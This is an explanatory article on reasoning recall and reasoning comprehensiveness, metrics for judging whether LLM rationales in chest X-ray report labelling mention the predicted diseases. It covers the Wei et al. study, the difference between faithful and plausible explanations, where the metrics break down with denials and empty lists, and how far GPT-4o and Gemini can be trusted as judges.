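# Reasoning recall and reasoning comprehensiveness: measuring whether LLM-generated clinical rationales support their predicted labels

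## Labels, rationales and what it means for one to support the other

Reasoning recall and reasoning comprehensiveness are two scores for the explanations that large language models (LLMs, programs trained to continue text) write when they sort clinical documents into disease categories. Wei, Lin and colleagues (2026) proposed both for chest X-ray reports in *Reinforcement Learning Improves LLM Accuracy and Reasoning in Disease Classification*. The model in their study produces a list of diseases and a rationale, which is a passage of free text that justifies the list. Reasoning recall is the fraction of the diseases actually in the report that the rationale mentions. Reasoning comprehensiveness is the fraction of the model's predicted diseases that the rationale mentions. It is harder to decide whether a mention amounts to support, because people use the word "support" to mean several things.

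### The task

A chest X-ray report is the text a radiologist dictates after looking at the image. Researchers who want to train image-reading software need the same information as tidy labels, and labelling by hand is slow. Wei and colleagues therefore prompt a small LLM, one that a hospital could run on its own machines without sending patient data elsewhere, to read each report and pick from 13 labels:

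- atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung), consolidation (air spaces filled with fluid or other matter), edema (fluid in the lung tissue), lung lesion, lung opacity and pneumonia;
- pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), pneumothorax (air around the lung) and "pleural other";
- cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) and enlarged cardiomediastinum (a widened outline of the heart and central chest);
- fracture, and support devices, meaning tubes and lines.

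The study calls all of these lung diseases, which is a loose description of a broken rib or a feeding tube.

The list matches the 14 observations that Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019) chose for *CheXpert*, a large public X-ray dataset, except that it omits "No Finding". They picked observations that were common in reports and clinically relevant, and included pneumonia, even though it is a clinical diagnosis, to represent images that suggested infection. Their software labelled each observation as positive, negative, uncertain or blank (not mentioned), and *CheXbert* (2020), a later labeller built on the BERT language model, kept those four outcomes. Wei and colleagues count only diseases that the radiologist reported as present, so they treat "no pneumothorax" the same as no mention of pneumothorax. Uncertain diseases were still a main source of disagreement when two people annotated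 100 of the test reports by hand.

A report can have several labels or none, so the task is multi-label classification, in effect 13 yes-or-no questions about each report. The hand-annotated test reports average between about 1.9 and 2.6 labels each, depending on the dataset. The model is instructed to write its reasoning first, based on phrases from the report, and then list the labels.

### Why anyone wants the reasons

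A clinician who gets only a list of labels can either trust it or reread the report. A rationale that points to the right phrase makes checking quicker, and some experimental evidence suggests that explanations help. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each, with CT or MRI scans rather than X-ray reports. Some worked alone, and others saw one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. Radiologists who saw a step-by-step explanation were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without help, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

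The 7.2-point figure is the relevant one here because it comes closest to isolating the effect of the explanation, but it is uncertain. With controls for experience, IT skills and other factors, the estimate was 7.0 points, with a 95% interval from −0.9 to 14.9. The step-by-step outputs themselves also had the right diagnosis slightly more often (80% of cases against 75%). A regression that adjusts for this still favours the explanations, but a comparison restricted to cases where every format was equally right or equally wrong finds no significant effect.

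The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance from the US regulator of drugs and medical devices, lists four criteria that software advising clinicians must meet to avoid regulation as a device. One is that the clinician can "independently review the basis" of a recommendation. The concern is automation bias, people's tendency to over-rely on a machine's suggestions. The FDA counts a radiology report as medical information, so a tool that reads reports could meet the criteria, unlike one that reads the X-ray itself. The guidance recommends plain descriptions of the inputs, the algorithm and its validation, plus relevant facts about the patient, but it does not require a free-text rationale.

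An auditor checking thousands of machine-generated labels wants to trace each one to the sentence it was based on. *From principles to practice*, a paper on governing clinical AI, similarly treats explainability for generative systems as traceability to identifiable sources. Explanations are also useful to developers. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) lists debugging among the reasons for wanting them, along with the "right to explanation" associated with European data-protection law.

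### One report, four labels

Take an invented report:

> Right chest tube in place. Small right pleural effusion. Mild atelectasis at the left base. Heart size is normal. No pneumothorax.

A radiologist would assign support devices, pleural effusion and atelectasis. Those are the ground-truth labels. Suppose the model predicts these three and adds pneumothorax, with this rationale:

> There is a chest tube, which is a support device. The heart is enlarged, and a failing heart lets fluid collect around the lungs, so there is a pleural effusion. Doctors insert chest tubes to let out air trapped around a collapsed lung, so there is a pneumothorax.

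The support devices label is correct, and the rationale supports it. Atelectasis is also correct, but the rationale doesn't mention it. Pleural effusion is correct for the wrong reason, since the radiologist wrote that the heart was normal. The effusion also didn't need to be inferred, because the radiologist had reported it directly. Pneumothorax is wrong, as the radiologist had explicitly ruled it out, but the rationale is persuasive. Chest tubes do treat pneumothorax, so a busy reader who saw only the rationale might accept the label.

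The usual classification scores compare predicted labels with ground-truth labels. Precision is the share of predicted labels that are correct, here 3 out of 4. Recall is the share of ground-truth labels that the model found, here 3 out of 3. F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), which comes to 0.86.

Wei and colleagues use micro-averaging for a whole test set: they pool the counts from all reports and labels before dividing. Suppose we add a second report whose true labels are cardiomegaly and edema, and the model finds only cardiomegaly. Across both reports, the model has made 5 predictions, 4 of them correct, and found 4 of the 5 true labels, so micro-averaged precision, recall and F1 are all 0.8. Macro-averaging computes F1 for each label separately and takes the mean. Four of the six labels here score 1, and edema and pneumothorax score 0, so macro-averaged F1 is 0.67.

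The choice between micro- and macro-averaging matters when some labels are rare, because common labels dominate a micro-average. When Irvin and colleagues tested how well their software spotted uncertain findings, F1 was 0.848 micro-averaged and 0.770 macro-averaged. The 100 hand-annotated reports from MIMIC-CXR, a public hospital collection that Wei and colleagues use, contain no cases of lung lesion or "pleural other", so being unable to recognise either would not lower a model's score on these reports.

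None of these formulas includes the rationale. Deleting the invented rationale or replacing it with unrelated text would leave precision on the first report at 0.75 and recall at 1.

### What "support" runs together

A rationale's "support" for the labels could mean coverage, grounding, plausibility or faithfulness, and the invented rationale performs differently on each.

Coverage means that the rationale addresses the label at all. The rationale covers three of the four labels, including the false pneumothorax, but not atelectasis. Reasoning recall and reasoning comprehensiveness are both based on coverage. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that they had no ground-truth rationales to compare against, so they mostly checked whether the rationale mentioned specific labels, and they leave a proper assessment of grounding to future work.

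A rationale is grounded if the source text supports its claims. The claim about the enlarged heart is ungrounded. The pneumothorax sentence is harder to classify, because the report mentions the chest tube and the general remark about chest tubes is true, but the conclusion contradicts what the radiologist wrote. Checking the grounding of each statement separately will therefore catch some bad rationales but miss others that reach a false label from true premises.

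*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) is the standard reference for the remaining two properties, plausibility and faithfulness. It defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to humans, and faithfulness as how accurately the explanation reflects the reasoning process that led the model to its output. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that plausibility holds whether or not the model was correct, which fits the pneumothorax case.

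An explanation can have either property without the other. The sentence about the chest tube and support devices has coverage, grounding and plausibility, but it may still be unfaithful. Support devices is one of the most common labels in the training data, and the model might have produced it largely because it is common, then generated a sentence to fit, and the text would look the same. Conversely, the bad reason for the effusion could be faithful if the model did misread the heart size and infer the fluid from it.

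Jacovi and Goldberg think it is dangerous to confuse an explanation's plausibility with its faithfulness. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind to give that judge. Two of their rules for testing faithfulness apply directly to rationales for labels. Human ratings of an explanation's quality cannot serve as the test, because a person who could see whether the explanation matched the model would not need the explanation. Human-provided correct answers cannot serve either, because explanations of wrong predictions must be testable too, and correct answers bring in people's ideas of what the model should have done. By that standard, reasoning recall does not test faithfulness, because it is calculated against the radiologists'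 labels. Reasoning comprehensiveness needs no correct answers, but it compares one part of the model's output with another without testing the process that produced them.

An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with it because the nicer-looking explanations accompany the correct answers, but they would learn nothing true about how the model decides. So the accuracy gains in the radiologist experiment, even if they hold up, don't establish whether the explanations are faithful.

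That experiment also suggests that readers are poor at spotting faulty explanations. Spitzer and colleagues found that when GPT-4's diagnosis was correct, radiologists in the step-by-step group followed it in 90.8% of cases with a correct explanation and 94.0% of cases with an incorrect one. When the diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, they followed the diagnosis 30.4% of the time, compared with 30.6% in the group that got little or no explanation. The researchers credit step-by-step reasoning with helping physicians catch the model's errors. Their figures support this when the comparison is with a list of five possible diagnoses, where radiologists followed the wrong top answer 80.0% of the time, but hardly when it is with output that had little or no explanation.

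### Copied words and written ones

Some rationales are extracted, meaning the system highlights words in the input as its reason. For the label "support devices", it would highlight "Right chest tube in place". *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark for extracted rationales, describes them as snippets that support outputs. An extracted rationale cannot include an enlarged heart that the input doesn't mention, but it can still highlight the chest tube as evidence of pneumothorax. In some designs, one component picks the snippet and the classifier receives only that snippet. DeYoung and colleagues regard such rationales as faithful by construction.

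A generated rationale is new text, so it can spell out an inference or connect two findings, but it can also be false. Atakishiyev and colleagues describe such explanations as generally after-the-fact narratives meant to convince, rather than verifiable logs of the model's computation. The rationales in the chest X-ray study are generated, although a good one will partly resemble an extracted rationale because the prompt asks for phrases from the report.

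The study produces its final rationale after choosing the labels. The fine-tuned model answers five times for each report, writing its reasons before its answer each time, and a majority vote settles the labels. The original model, without the fine-tuning, then receives the five rationales and the winning list and writes one summary to explain that list. The summary may work well for a reader who wants to check the labels, but it is hard to say whose reasoning it could be faithful to, because the labels come from a vote and a different model wrote the summary.

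### Training the model and grading the rationale

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) further trains a model that already handles general text, using inputs paired with the desired output. Wei and colleagues used 2,000 reports with labels from GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model, and left the rationale blank in every one. The training therefore rewards the model for giving good labels followed by no explanation.

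Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a kind of reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scores instead of worked answers. The model writes several outputs for the same input, a reward function scores each, and training makes the outputs that score higher than the rest of the group more likely. Here the reward depended on correct labels and format. An empty rationale, or one that only repeated the label list, received no credit for format, but the reward function did not penalize wrong reasons.

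An LLM judge is a language model prompted to grade another model's output. It costs far less than a radiologist's time, and it can recognise that "fluid around the right lung" describes pleural effusion, which a search for the label's name would miss. It can also be wrong or biased, as Wei and colleagues acknowledge. Their main judge was GPT-4o, which had also supplied the training labels.

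## How the two scores are calculated

Both scores come from comparing lists of labels. For a single report, let L be the ground-truth labels, G the predicted labels and M the labels that the rationale mentions. Then:

reasoning recall = |L ∩ M| / |L|

reasoning comprehensiveness = |G ∩ M| / |G|

The symbol ∩ denotes the labels that two lists share, and the vertical bars denote how many there are. Wei and colleagues write both formulas as sums, which give the same results.

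Each score replaces one set in a familiar formula. For a single document, label recall is |L ∩ G| / |L| and label precision is |L ∩ G| / |G|. *Comparing published multi-label classifier performance measures* (2015) takes these definitions from earlier work by Godbole and Sarawagi. Replacing G with M in label recall gives reasoning recall, |L ∩ M| / |L|, which scores the rationale as if it were the prediction. Replacing L with M in label precision gives comprehensiveness, |M ∩ G| / |G|, which scores the prediction as if the rationale supplied the true labels.

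The denominator of reasoning recall, L, comes from the radiologist, while the denominator of comprehensiveness, G, is the model's own list of predicted labels. A model that predicts only edema and writes one sentence about it therefore has a comprehensiveness of 1, however many other findings it missed. Because comprehensiveness doesn't use L, a hospital could calculate it on reports that nobody has labelled. When the model gets every label right, G equals L and the two scores are identical.

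M is harder to obtain than L and G, which are already lists, because a person or a model has to read the rationale and identify the diseases it mentions. In the study, an LLM judge did this. For now, we assume that M is known.

### A worked example

Suppose a radiologist finds edema, pleural effusion, cardiomegaly and support devices in a report. The model predicts edema, pleural effusion and pneumonia, and its rationale mentions edema, pneumonia and an enlarged heart.

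| Label | True (L) | Predicted (G) | Mentioned (M) | Counts towards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edema | yes | yes | yes | both scores |
| Pleural effusion | yes | yes | no | neither |
| Cardiomegaly | yes | no | yes | reasoning recall |
| Support devices | yes | no | no | neither |
| Pneumonia | no | yes | yes | comprehensiveness |

The rationale mentions two of the four true diseases, so reasoning recall is 2/4. It mentions two of the three predicted diseases, so comprehensiveness is 2/3. Label recall and label precision for this report also happen to be 2/4 and 2/3, but they count different sets of diseases. For example, label recall counts edema and pleural effusion, while reasoning recall counts edema and cardiomegaly.

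Pneumonia is a false prediction, and it adds as much to comprehensiveness as edema does. This is defensible if the aim is to measure whether each prediction comes with something a reader can check, since wrong predictions most need checking. However, a model can get every prediction wrong and still have a comprehensiveness of 1.

Cardiomegaly is the opposite case. The model never predicted it, but it counts towards reasoning recall because the rationale mentions it. A clinician reading the rationale would learn about the enlarged heart, but a researcher who collected only the predicted labels would miss it. *HERO* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a method for training models to write chest X-ray reports from the images, uses a stricter count. Its SDR score has the same denominator as reasoning recall, but a disease counts only if it is true, predicted and present in the reasoning. Only edema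 meets all three conditions here, so the score would be 1/4 instead of 2/4.

Neither of Wei and colleagues' scores measures the share of diseases mentioned in the rationale that the model also predicted, |G ∩ M| / |M|. In the example, this share is 2/3 because the rationale mentions cardiomegaly but the model does not predict it. Zhao and colleagues' self-consistency score is an F1 between the diseases in the reasoning and those in the answer, so it combines this share with the share of predicted diseases that the reasoning mentions.

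### The link with label recall

Reasoning recall depends partly on how accurate the labels are. Suppose the rationale mentions every predicted label, so that comprehensiveness is 1. Then every disease in G is also in M. Any true disease that the model predicted is therefore a true disease that the rationale mentions, which gives

|L ∩ M| ≥ |L ∩ G|

and, after dividing both sides by |L|, reasoning recall ≥ label recall. A model that always mentions what it predicts cannot have a reasoning recall below its label recall.

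If the rationale leaves out some predicted labels, the guaranteed minimum for reasoning recall falls. Each omission can remove at most one disease from the overlap, so |L ∩ M| is at least |L ∩ G| minus the number of predicted labels the rationale omits. In the worked example, the model predicted two true diseases and failed to mention one predicted label (pleural effusion), so the guaranteed minimum is 1/4. The actual score is 2/4 because the mention of cardiomegaly makes up for the omission. In the study, the fully trained version of LLaMA 3.1-8B had a lower reasoning recall (0.798) than label recall (0.983) on MIDRC, a test set of 50 radiologist-labelled reports. Its comprehensiveness was 0.805.

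Reasoning recall can also exceed label recall, but only if the rationale mentions true diseases that are missing from the predictions. After the same training, Qwen 2.5-3B, another of the small models, had a reasoning recall of 0.725 and a label recall of 0.653 on the MIMIC-CXR reports. The voting procedure may be one cause of this gap, because a disease named in only two of the five answers would lose the vote but could still appear in the summary of all five.

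If a rationale only restates the predicted list, M equals G, so comprehensiveness is 1 and reasoning recall equals label recall, even though the rationale adds no information to the labels. If a rationale names all 13 labels, M contains both L and G, so both scores are 1. Wei and colleagues tell their judge to give no credit for bare repetition of a list, but the formulas include no such safeguard.

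A less blatant version, pasting the same sentence about an opacity, an effusion and a tube under every report, would be harder to catch. On MIDRC, radiologists found lung opacity in 98% of reports, pleural effusion in 78% and support devices in 70%. Those three make up about 95% of all the true labels in the set, so the pasted sentence would mention about that share of the true diseases, well above LLaMA's 0.798.

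If training makes a model's labels more accurate and the model still names whatever it predicts in its explanations, reasoning recall will rise even if the quality of the explanations stays the same. Comparisons of two models' reasoning recall should therefore include their label recall.

### Why there is no reasoning precision

Wei and colleagues define a third score, reasoning precision, but reject it because rationales often mention a disease in order to deny it. Reasoning precision is the share of mentioned diseases that are in the ground-truth list, |L ∩ M| / |M|, so it would penalize a rationale for naming every disease. The rationale that names all 13 labels would score 4/13. But the formula would also penalize a rationale that correctly says "no pneumonia", because it mentions a disease that is not in the ground-truth list.

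According to *NegBio* (2017), which introduced a rule-based tool for detecting negation and uncertainty, negative and uncertain findings are frequent in radiology reports, and software that doesn't distinguish them from positive findings may return many irrelevant results. The rationales in Wei and colleagues' study are supposed to draw on phrases from the report, so they probably include many negative findings too.

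But the argument against precision also applies to the two scores the paper uses, because it depends on counting a denied disease as mentioned, and all three formulas use the same M. If the rationale in the worked example also included "no pleural effusion", that statement would be false, because the radiologist did find an effusion, and it would contradict the model's own prediction. Yet counting it as a mention would add a disease to M that is in both L and G, raising reasoning recall from 2/4 to 3/4 and comprehensiveness from 2/3 to 3/3.

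The table shows what happens to the example under several different rationales, with L and G unchanged and denials counted as mentions.

| Rationale | Reasoning recall | Comprehensiveness | Reasoning precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2/4 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Original plus "no pleural effusion" (false) | 3/4 | 3/3 | 3/4 |
| Original plus "no pneumothorax" (true) | 2/4 | 2/3 | 2/4 |
| Restates the predicted labels | 2/4 | 3/3 | 2/3 |
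| Names all 13 labels | 4/4 | 3/3 | 4/13 |

The false denial improves all three scores, whereas the true denial improves none of them and lowers precision. Dropping precision therefore removes the penalty for true denials but leaves the credit for false ones.

The obvious fix is to leave denied diseases out of M. Researchers who extract labels from radiology reports have long treated mention and denial as separate questions. *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* (2019) tested two labelling programs on three tasks, using 687 reports that a radiologist had labelled by hand. The first task counted any positive, negative or uncertain label as a mention, and a blank as no mention. The other two tested whether the programs recognised negation and uncertainty. Wei and colleagues' M resembles the output of the first task alone.

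Zhao and colleagues show what the scores look like after the repair. They count a disease as present in the reasoning only if an automatic labeller marks it as present or uncertain there, so "no pneumothorax" does not count. With M defined this way, two of their other scores are near relatives of the ones above:

- UDR, the share of predicted diseases that the reasoning does not back up, equals 1 minus comprehensiveness.
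- FRR, the share of diseases in the reasoning that are not true, equals 1 minus reasoning precision. They leave out cases where the ground truth itself is uncertain.

In the worked example, UDR and FRR are both 1/3, and adding "no pleural effusion" changes neither. So reasoning precision is usable once denials are excluded from M. It would also detect a rationale that names every label, provided the rationale asserts the diseases instead of denying them.

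This repair depends on recognising denials reliably, which is harder than searching for the word "no". *PromptRad* (2026), a study of labelling radiology reports with little training data, compared its trained model with the NegBio tool and found that NegBio usually failed to negate a finding when the label's name appeared in a negative description. The abbreviation "R/O" ("rule out") could also cause errors. Any such mistake would put a denied disease back into M.

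The scores also need a rule for uncertain statements, such as "cannot exclude pneumonia". Zhao and colleagues use two rules in one paper. The reward they use in training counts an uncertain mention as no support for the disease, while the evaluation scores above count it as support. Either rule is reasonable, but they can give different scores for the same text. The stricter rule would more closely match the ground truth used by Wei and colleagues, who count only diseases that the report states are present.

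Leaving denials out also means that neither score credits a rationale for explaining why a chest tube does not imply a pneumothorax, even though that explanation is useful. One alternative is to check whether the rationale describes each item correctly instead of whether it mentions the item. *Reading the Mask* (2026), which generates rationales for breast MRI findings from a structured record, measures the share of the record's fields that the rationale expresses correctly. For a field marked as not assessed, the correct statement is that it does not apply. The paper calls this share faithfulness, although it measures agreement with the record and not how a model reached its answer. The paper also reports an omission rate, for fields that the rationale leaves out, and a hallucination rate, for statements that the record does not support.

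Under a rule like that, "no pneumothorax" would be correct in the worked example and "no pleural effusion" would be an error. However, the evaluator would need a true status for every label, including the absent ones. For chest X-ray reports, the evaluator would have to decide whether a report that doesn't mention a fracture should be treated the same as one that says there is no fracture. Wei and colleagues' ground truth does not record that distinction.

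*MedCaseReasoning* (2025) also uses the name reasoning recall, but for a different metric, the share of a clinician's written reasons that appear in a model's reasoning. It leaves out precision because published case reports may not list every valid reason, so a reason missing from a case report could still be a good one. That problem hardly arises with 13 fixed labels, where the radiologists were told to reread the whole report and list every label they could identify.

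### Several reports, and reports with no labels

The formulas score one rationale at a time, and Wei and colleagues do not state how they combine the scores over a test set. One usual way is to score each report and take the mean, as *MedCaseReasoning* does with its cases. The other is to pool the counts from all reports and divide once, as in the micro-averaged accuracy figures.

Averaging the scores of individual reports and pooling labels across reports can give quite different results. If one report has four true labels and its rationale mentions two, and another has one true label and its rationale mentions it, the mean score is 0.75 but the pooled score is 3/5, or 0.6. Pooling gives more weight to reports with more true labels.

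The published scores appear to be pooled across reports. On MIDRC, seven of the eight non-zero reasoning recalls for the three main models match whole multiples of 1/119 to three decimals, as do those models' label recalls. Averages of 50 separate fractions would be unlikely to produce this pattern. This suggests that the set contains 119 true labels, but the study's reported average of 2.59 labels per report implies about 130. The reason for the mismatch is unclear.

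If the scores are pooled, the counts behind LLaMA's results on MIDRC can be worked out from them. The model predicted 123 labels, including 117 of the 119 true ones. Its rationales mentioned 99 of the predicted labels and 95 of the true ones. Since they left out 24 predicted labels, the earlier derivation gives a minimum of 117 − 24 = 93 true labels mentioned, two fewer than the actual count. In this case, label accuracy and comprehensiveness together almost determine reasoning recall, so it adds very little information.

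How to handle empty lists also depends on the choice between averaging and pooling. A normal chest X-ray has no true labels, so L is empty and reasoning recall is 0/0. If the model predicts nothing, G is empty and comprehensiveness is 0/0. The prompt allows an empty list, so these cases are not unusual, but the paper gives no rule for scoring either.

When a score is averaged over reports, the way normal reports are handled can affect the result more than anything else. For example, suppose four of ten reports are normal and the other six have an average reasoning recall of 0.5. With the same rationales, the overall score is 0.5 if the normal reports are left out, 0.7 if each counts as 1, and 0.3 if each counts as 0.

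Pooling avoids the division by zero, since an empty list adds nothing to the top or bottom of the fraction. But then a rationale for a normal report cannot affect reasoning recall, however bad it is. If the model wrongly predicts pneumonia for a healthy patient and explains it at length, reasoning recall does not change and comprehensiveness rises, unless it was already 1. Similarly, predicting nothing for a patient with four findings does not lower a model's pooled comprehensiveness.

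Wei and colleagues do state a convention for the accuracy part of their training reward, which is the average of label precision and label recall. When the model predicts nothing, both count as 1 if there are no true labels (G is empty) and 0 if there are some. The convention does not cover a model that predicts a disease in a normal report, where precision is 0 but recall is still 0/0. It also does not transfer neatly to the reasoning scores. If it were applied to comprehensiveness, the score for an empty prediction would depend on the ground truth, and one could no longer calculate comprehensiveness without a radiologist.

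A score for a single report is crude, even when no list is empty. Reports in the test sets have roughly two true labels on average, and with two labels reasoning recall can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. With one label it can only be 0 or 1. If the judge makes an error on one phrase in a report with two labels, the score changes by 50 percentage points. The same error changes the score over the 119 pooled labels of MIDRC by less than one point. The scores are therefore better suited to comparing models over a whole test set than to deciding whether a particular rationale is good enough to show a clinician.

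## How an LLM judge decides that a label is covered

Wei and colleagues had GPT-4o read each rationale to find M, the set of diseases it mentions. In their published prompt, they also told GPT-4o to check every part of the rationale against the report, but the formulas for the two scores don't include the results of that check.

### The judge's instructions

GPT-4o receives the radiology report, the predicted labels and the rationale. It does not receive the ground-truth labels, so the comparison with L has to happen afterwards. The prompt tells it to:

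1. split the rationale into parts with separate meanings, which the prompt calls phrases although most are whole sentences;
2. mark each phrase true or false, depending on whether the report supports it;
3. name the diseases that each phrase targets, choosing from the 13 labels (a phrase can target several or none);
4. return an empty list if there is no rationale, or if the rationale clearly just repeats a list or makes no sense.

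Under the last instruction, a rationale that only repeats labels leaves M empty, so both scores are 0 however good the labels are. After supervised fine-tuning, LLaMA only reproduced its disease list, so it scored 0 on all three test sets. If a rationale explains one disease properly and then lists four others, it does more than repeat labels, and the prompt has no rule for whether the other four count.

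The prompt includes a worked example. Its report describes a growing cluster of opacities in the right lower lung, an enlarged heart, a slowly progressing pneumonia, and a possible small effusion or pneumothorax on the right. The model has predicted pneumonia, pleural effusion, pneumothorax and support devices. The example divides the rationale into five phrases, paraphrased here:

| Phrase in the rationale | Does the report support it? | Target disease |
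|---|---|---|
| There is a cluster of opacities in the right lower lung | yes | lung opacity |
| A pneumonia has developed | yes | pneumonia |
| There are effusions on both sides | no, only on the right | pleural effusion |
| There may be a small pneumothorax at the right lung base | yes, near enough: the report has the right side but not the base | pneumothorax |
| The report mentions support devices, such as a chest tube | no | support devices |

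### A mention is enough

All four predicted labels appear in the last column, so comprehensiveness is 4/4. The rationale's mention of a chest tube is fabricated, since the report doesn't mention one, but it counts as much toward the score as the mention of pneumonia.

Suppose instead that a label counted only if at least one supported phrase targeted it. If S is the set of labels that pass this test, then:

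grounded comprehensiveness = |G ∩ S| / |G|

Only pneumonia and pneumothorax pass, so the example would score 2/4. Every label in S is also in M, so the grounded score cannot be higher than the published one.

In their main text, Wei and colleagues describe comprehensiveness as the share of predicted diseases "supported by explicit reasoning", but their formula counts mentions. They acknowledge that they mainly measured mentions, and they leave checks of grounding to future work. Their judge had already made a version of that check for every phrase, so they could have computed the stricter score without further judging, but none of their tables includes it.

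The example gives no ground-truth labels, but they would probably be cardiomegaly, lung opacity and pneumonia, because the study counts only findings that the report states as present. Reasoning recall would then be 2/3 with or without the grounding requirement, because the report supports the phrases about opacity and pneumonia. So a rationale can contain two false statements without affecting its recall, even when grounding is required.

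Requiring grounding also makes the score depend on how strict the judge is about details. The effusion phrase fails because it gets the side wrong, although the report mentions a possible effusion on the right. The pneumothorax phrase passes even though its location is slightly off. The score would be 3/4 if the judge accepted both phrases and 1/4 if it rejected both.

The pneumothorax phrase is grounded, because it repeats the report's statement that there *may* be a pneumothorax. But uncertain findings are not supposed to get a label in this study, so the prediction the phrase is meant to justify is probably wrong.

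Requiring grounding doesn't solve the problem of denials either. The judge could mark a correctly copied "no pneumothorax" as supported and name pneumothorax as its target, so even the grounded score could credit a sentence that contradicts the prediction. To prevent this, the judge would have to check whether each phrase is evidence for the label. The prompt's instructions list whether the phrase leads to the answer as an item, but don't explain it, and the worked example and output format omit it.

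### One disease or several

The output format also conflicts with the prompt. GPT-4o's answer has to follow a JSON schema, a machine-readable template with fixed fields. The prompt asks for a list of target diseases for each phrase, but the template has one text field, named in the singular, and prohibits extra fields.

GPT-4o could divide a phrase such as "opacity at the left base, due to atelectasis and pneumonia" into three phrases, put three names in the one field, or name only one disease. If it names only one, the others are left out of M and both scores may be too low. If it puts all three in the field, the result depends on the program that reads the field. The program must also handle variations in spelling, because the template accepts any text. The worked example has "Pleural effusion" where the label list has "Pleural Effusion", and a program that required an exact match would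 miss it.

The paper doesn't describe how the judge's answers became scores. It names a GitHub repository for its code, and only that code could show how the program handled phrases with several targets. Until someone checks it, the published scores could be too high because they count ungrounded mentions, or too low because the template dropped diseases.

### The repeat with Gemini

GPT-4o had also labelled the training reports. If it tends to treat a certain phrase as a sign of a certain disease, the small models could learn that tendency from its labels, and GPT-4o would then accept their explanations. To avoid this, Wei and colleagues repeated the evaluation with Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model. They report that their conclusions held, but that Gemini consistently overestimated both scores. They think this happened because Gemini sometimes counted a simple mention of a disease as coverage,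 even when the mention came straight from the report.

This complaint is odd because the formulas count mentions. In the worked example, the bare statement that a pneumonia has developed earns credit for pneumonia, and the small models are instructed to give phrases from the report. The researchers seem to have intended a standard between naming a disease and explaining it, but the prompt doesn't define it. Calling Gemini's scores overestimates also assumes that GPT-4o's were right, and the study has no human count of M to confirm that.

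"Consistently" is too strong as well. The supplementary tables allow 54 comparisons: three models at three stages of training, on three test sets, with two scores each. Gemini's score is higher in 38, lower in 8 and equal in 8. Six of the ties are zeros for LLaMA. Without those six, Gemini's scores average about 7 percentage points higher for reasoning recall and 3 points higher for comprehensiveness. Individual gaps can be much larger, as these pairs show. Phi-3 is the study's third small model, and NIH-CXR is a test set of 50 reports.

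| Model and stage | Test set | Score | GPT-4o | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, no fine-tuning | NIH-CXR | reasoning recall | 0.462 | 0.681 |
| Phi-3, fully trained | NIH-CXR | reasoning recall | 0.692 | 0.842 |
| Qwen, fully trained | MIMIC-CXR | comprehensiveness | 0.922 | 0.852 |
| LLaMA, no fine-tuning | MIDRC | reasoning recall | 0.277 | 0.134 |

The two judges also worked from different prompts, so the gap isn't purely a difference between models. Gemini's prompt states twice that a target disease can come from the predicted list. It also tells the judge to pay special attention to support devices, because the judge has to infer that label from the text. Radiologists found support devices in about 70% of the NIH-CXR and MIDRC reports, so this hint alone could raise the scores there. The hint about the predicted list should mostly affect comprehensiveness, yet recall rose more,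 perhaps because comprehensiveness was already high. Gemini's scores would also be higher if its output could hold several diseases per phrase while GPT-4o's could hold only one.

The main training result mostly holds with either judge. With GPT-4o as the judge, adding reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning raised each score in eight of the nine combinations of model and test set. With Gemini, it raised reasoning recall in seven and comprehensiveness in all nine.

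Rankings of the models are less reliable. On MIMIC-CXR, GPT-4o gave the fully trained Qwen the highest reasoning recall (0.725, against 0.714 for Phi-3 and 0.647 for LLaMA), while Gemini gave it the lowest (0.699, against 0.778 for Phi-3 and 0.716 for LLaMA). The confidence intervals overlap under either judge, so neither ranking means much, but the choice of judge can change which model appears best.

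### How well medical LLM judges agree with clinicians

Wei and colleagues did not check the judge's phrase-by-phrase output against a person's. Two radiologists compared pairs of rationales from different training stages, but they chose the more accurate one and did not mark which diseases each covered. Evidence about the judge's reliability must therefore come from other studies, and it is more encouraging for some parts of the judge's task than for others.

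Naming the disease that a phrase is about should be the easy part of the judge's task. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), GPT-5.1 performed similarly narrow tasks, such as extracting the diagnoses from an answer or finding a diagnosis's position in a list. A clinician checked the results and found precision of at least 0.95 and recall of at least 0.96 for every task. GPT-5.1 is much newer than the GPT-4o version used here, so those figures are probably somewhat high for M.

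There is little evidence on this kind of task, even though LLM judges have become popular. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies and found that GPT-4o was the most common judge, used in 34 of them. Most of the studies on processing clinical text had judges grade whole notes or summaries. Only one dealt with entity linking (matching words in a text to standard terms), and two with extracting structured data.

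Checking a statement against a patient's record is harder, but judges seem to do it fairly well. *Artificial Authority*, a review by Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues (2026), describes VeriFact, which checks statements in hospital summaries against the patient's record. Its best version agreed with the clinicians' verdict on 92.7% of sentences and 88.8% of smaller, single-fact claims. Agreement among the clinicians themselves ranged from 66.6% to 88.5%, depending on the type of text. VeriFact has to search a long record for the relevant facts, whereas the judge of a chest X-ray rationale is given the whole report, which is short. The support marks may well have been good enough to report, so it is more regrettable that they went unused.

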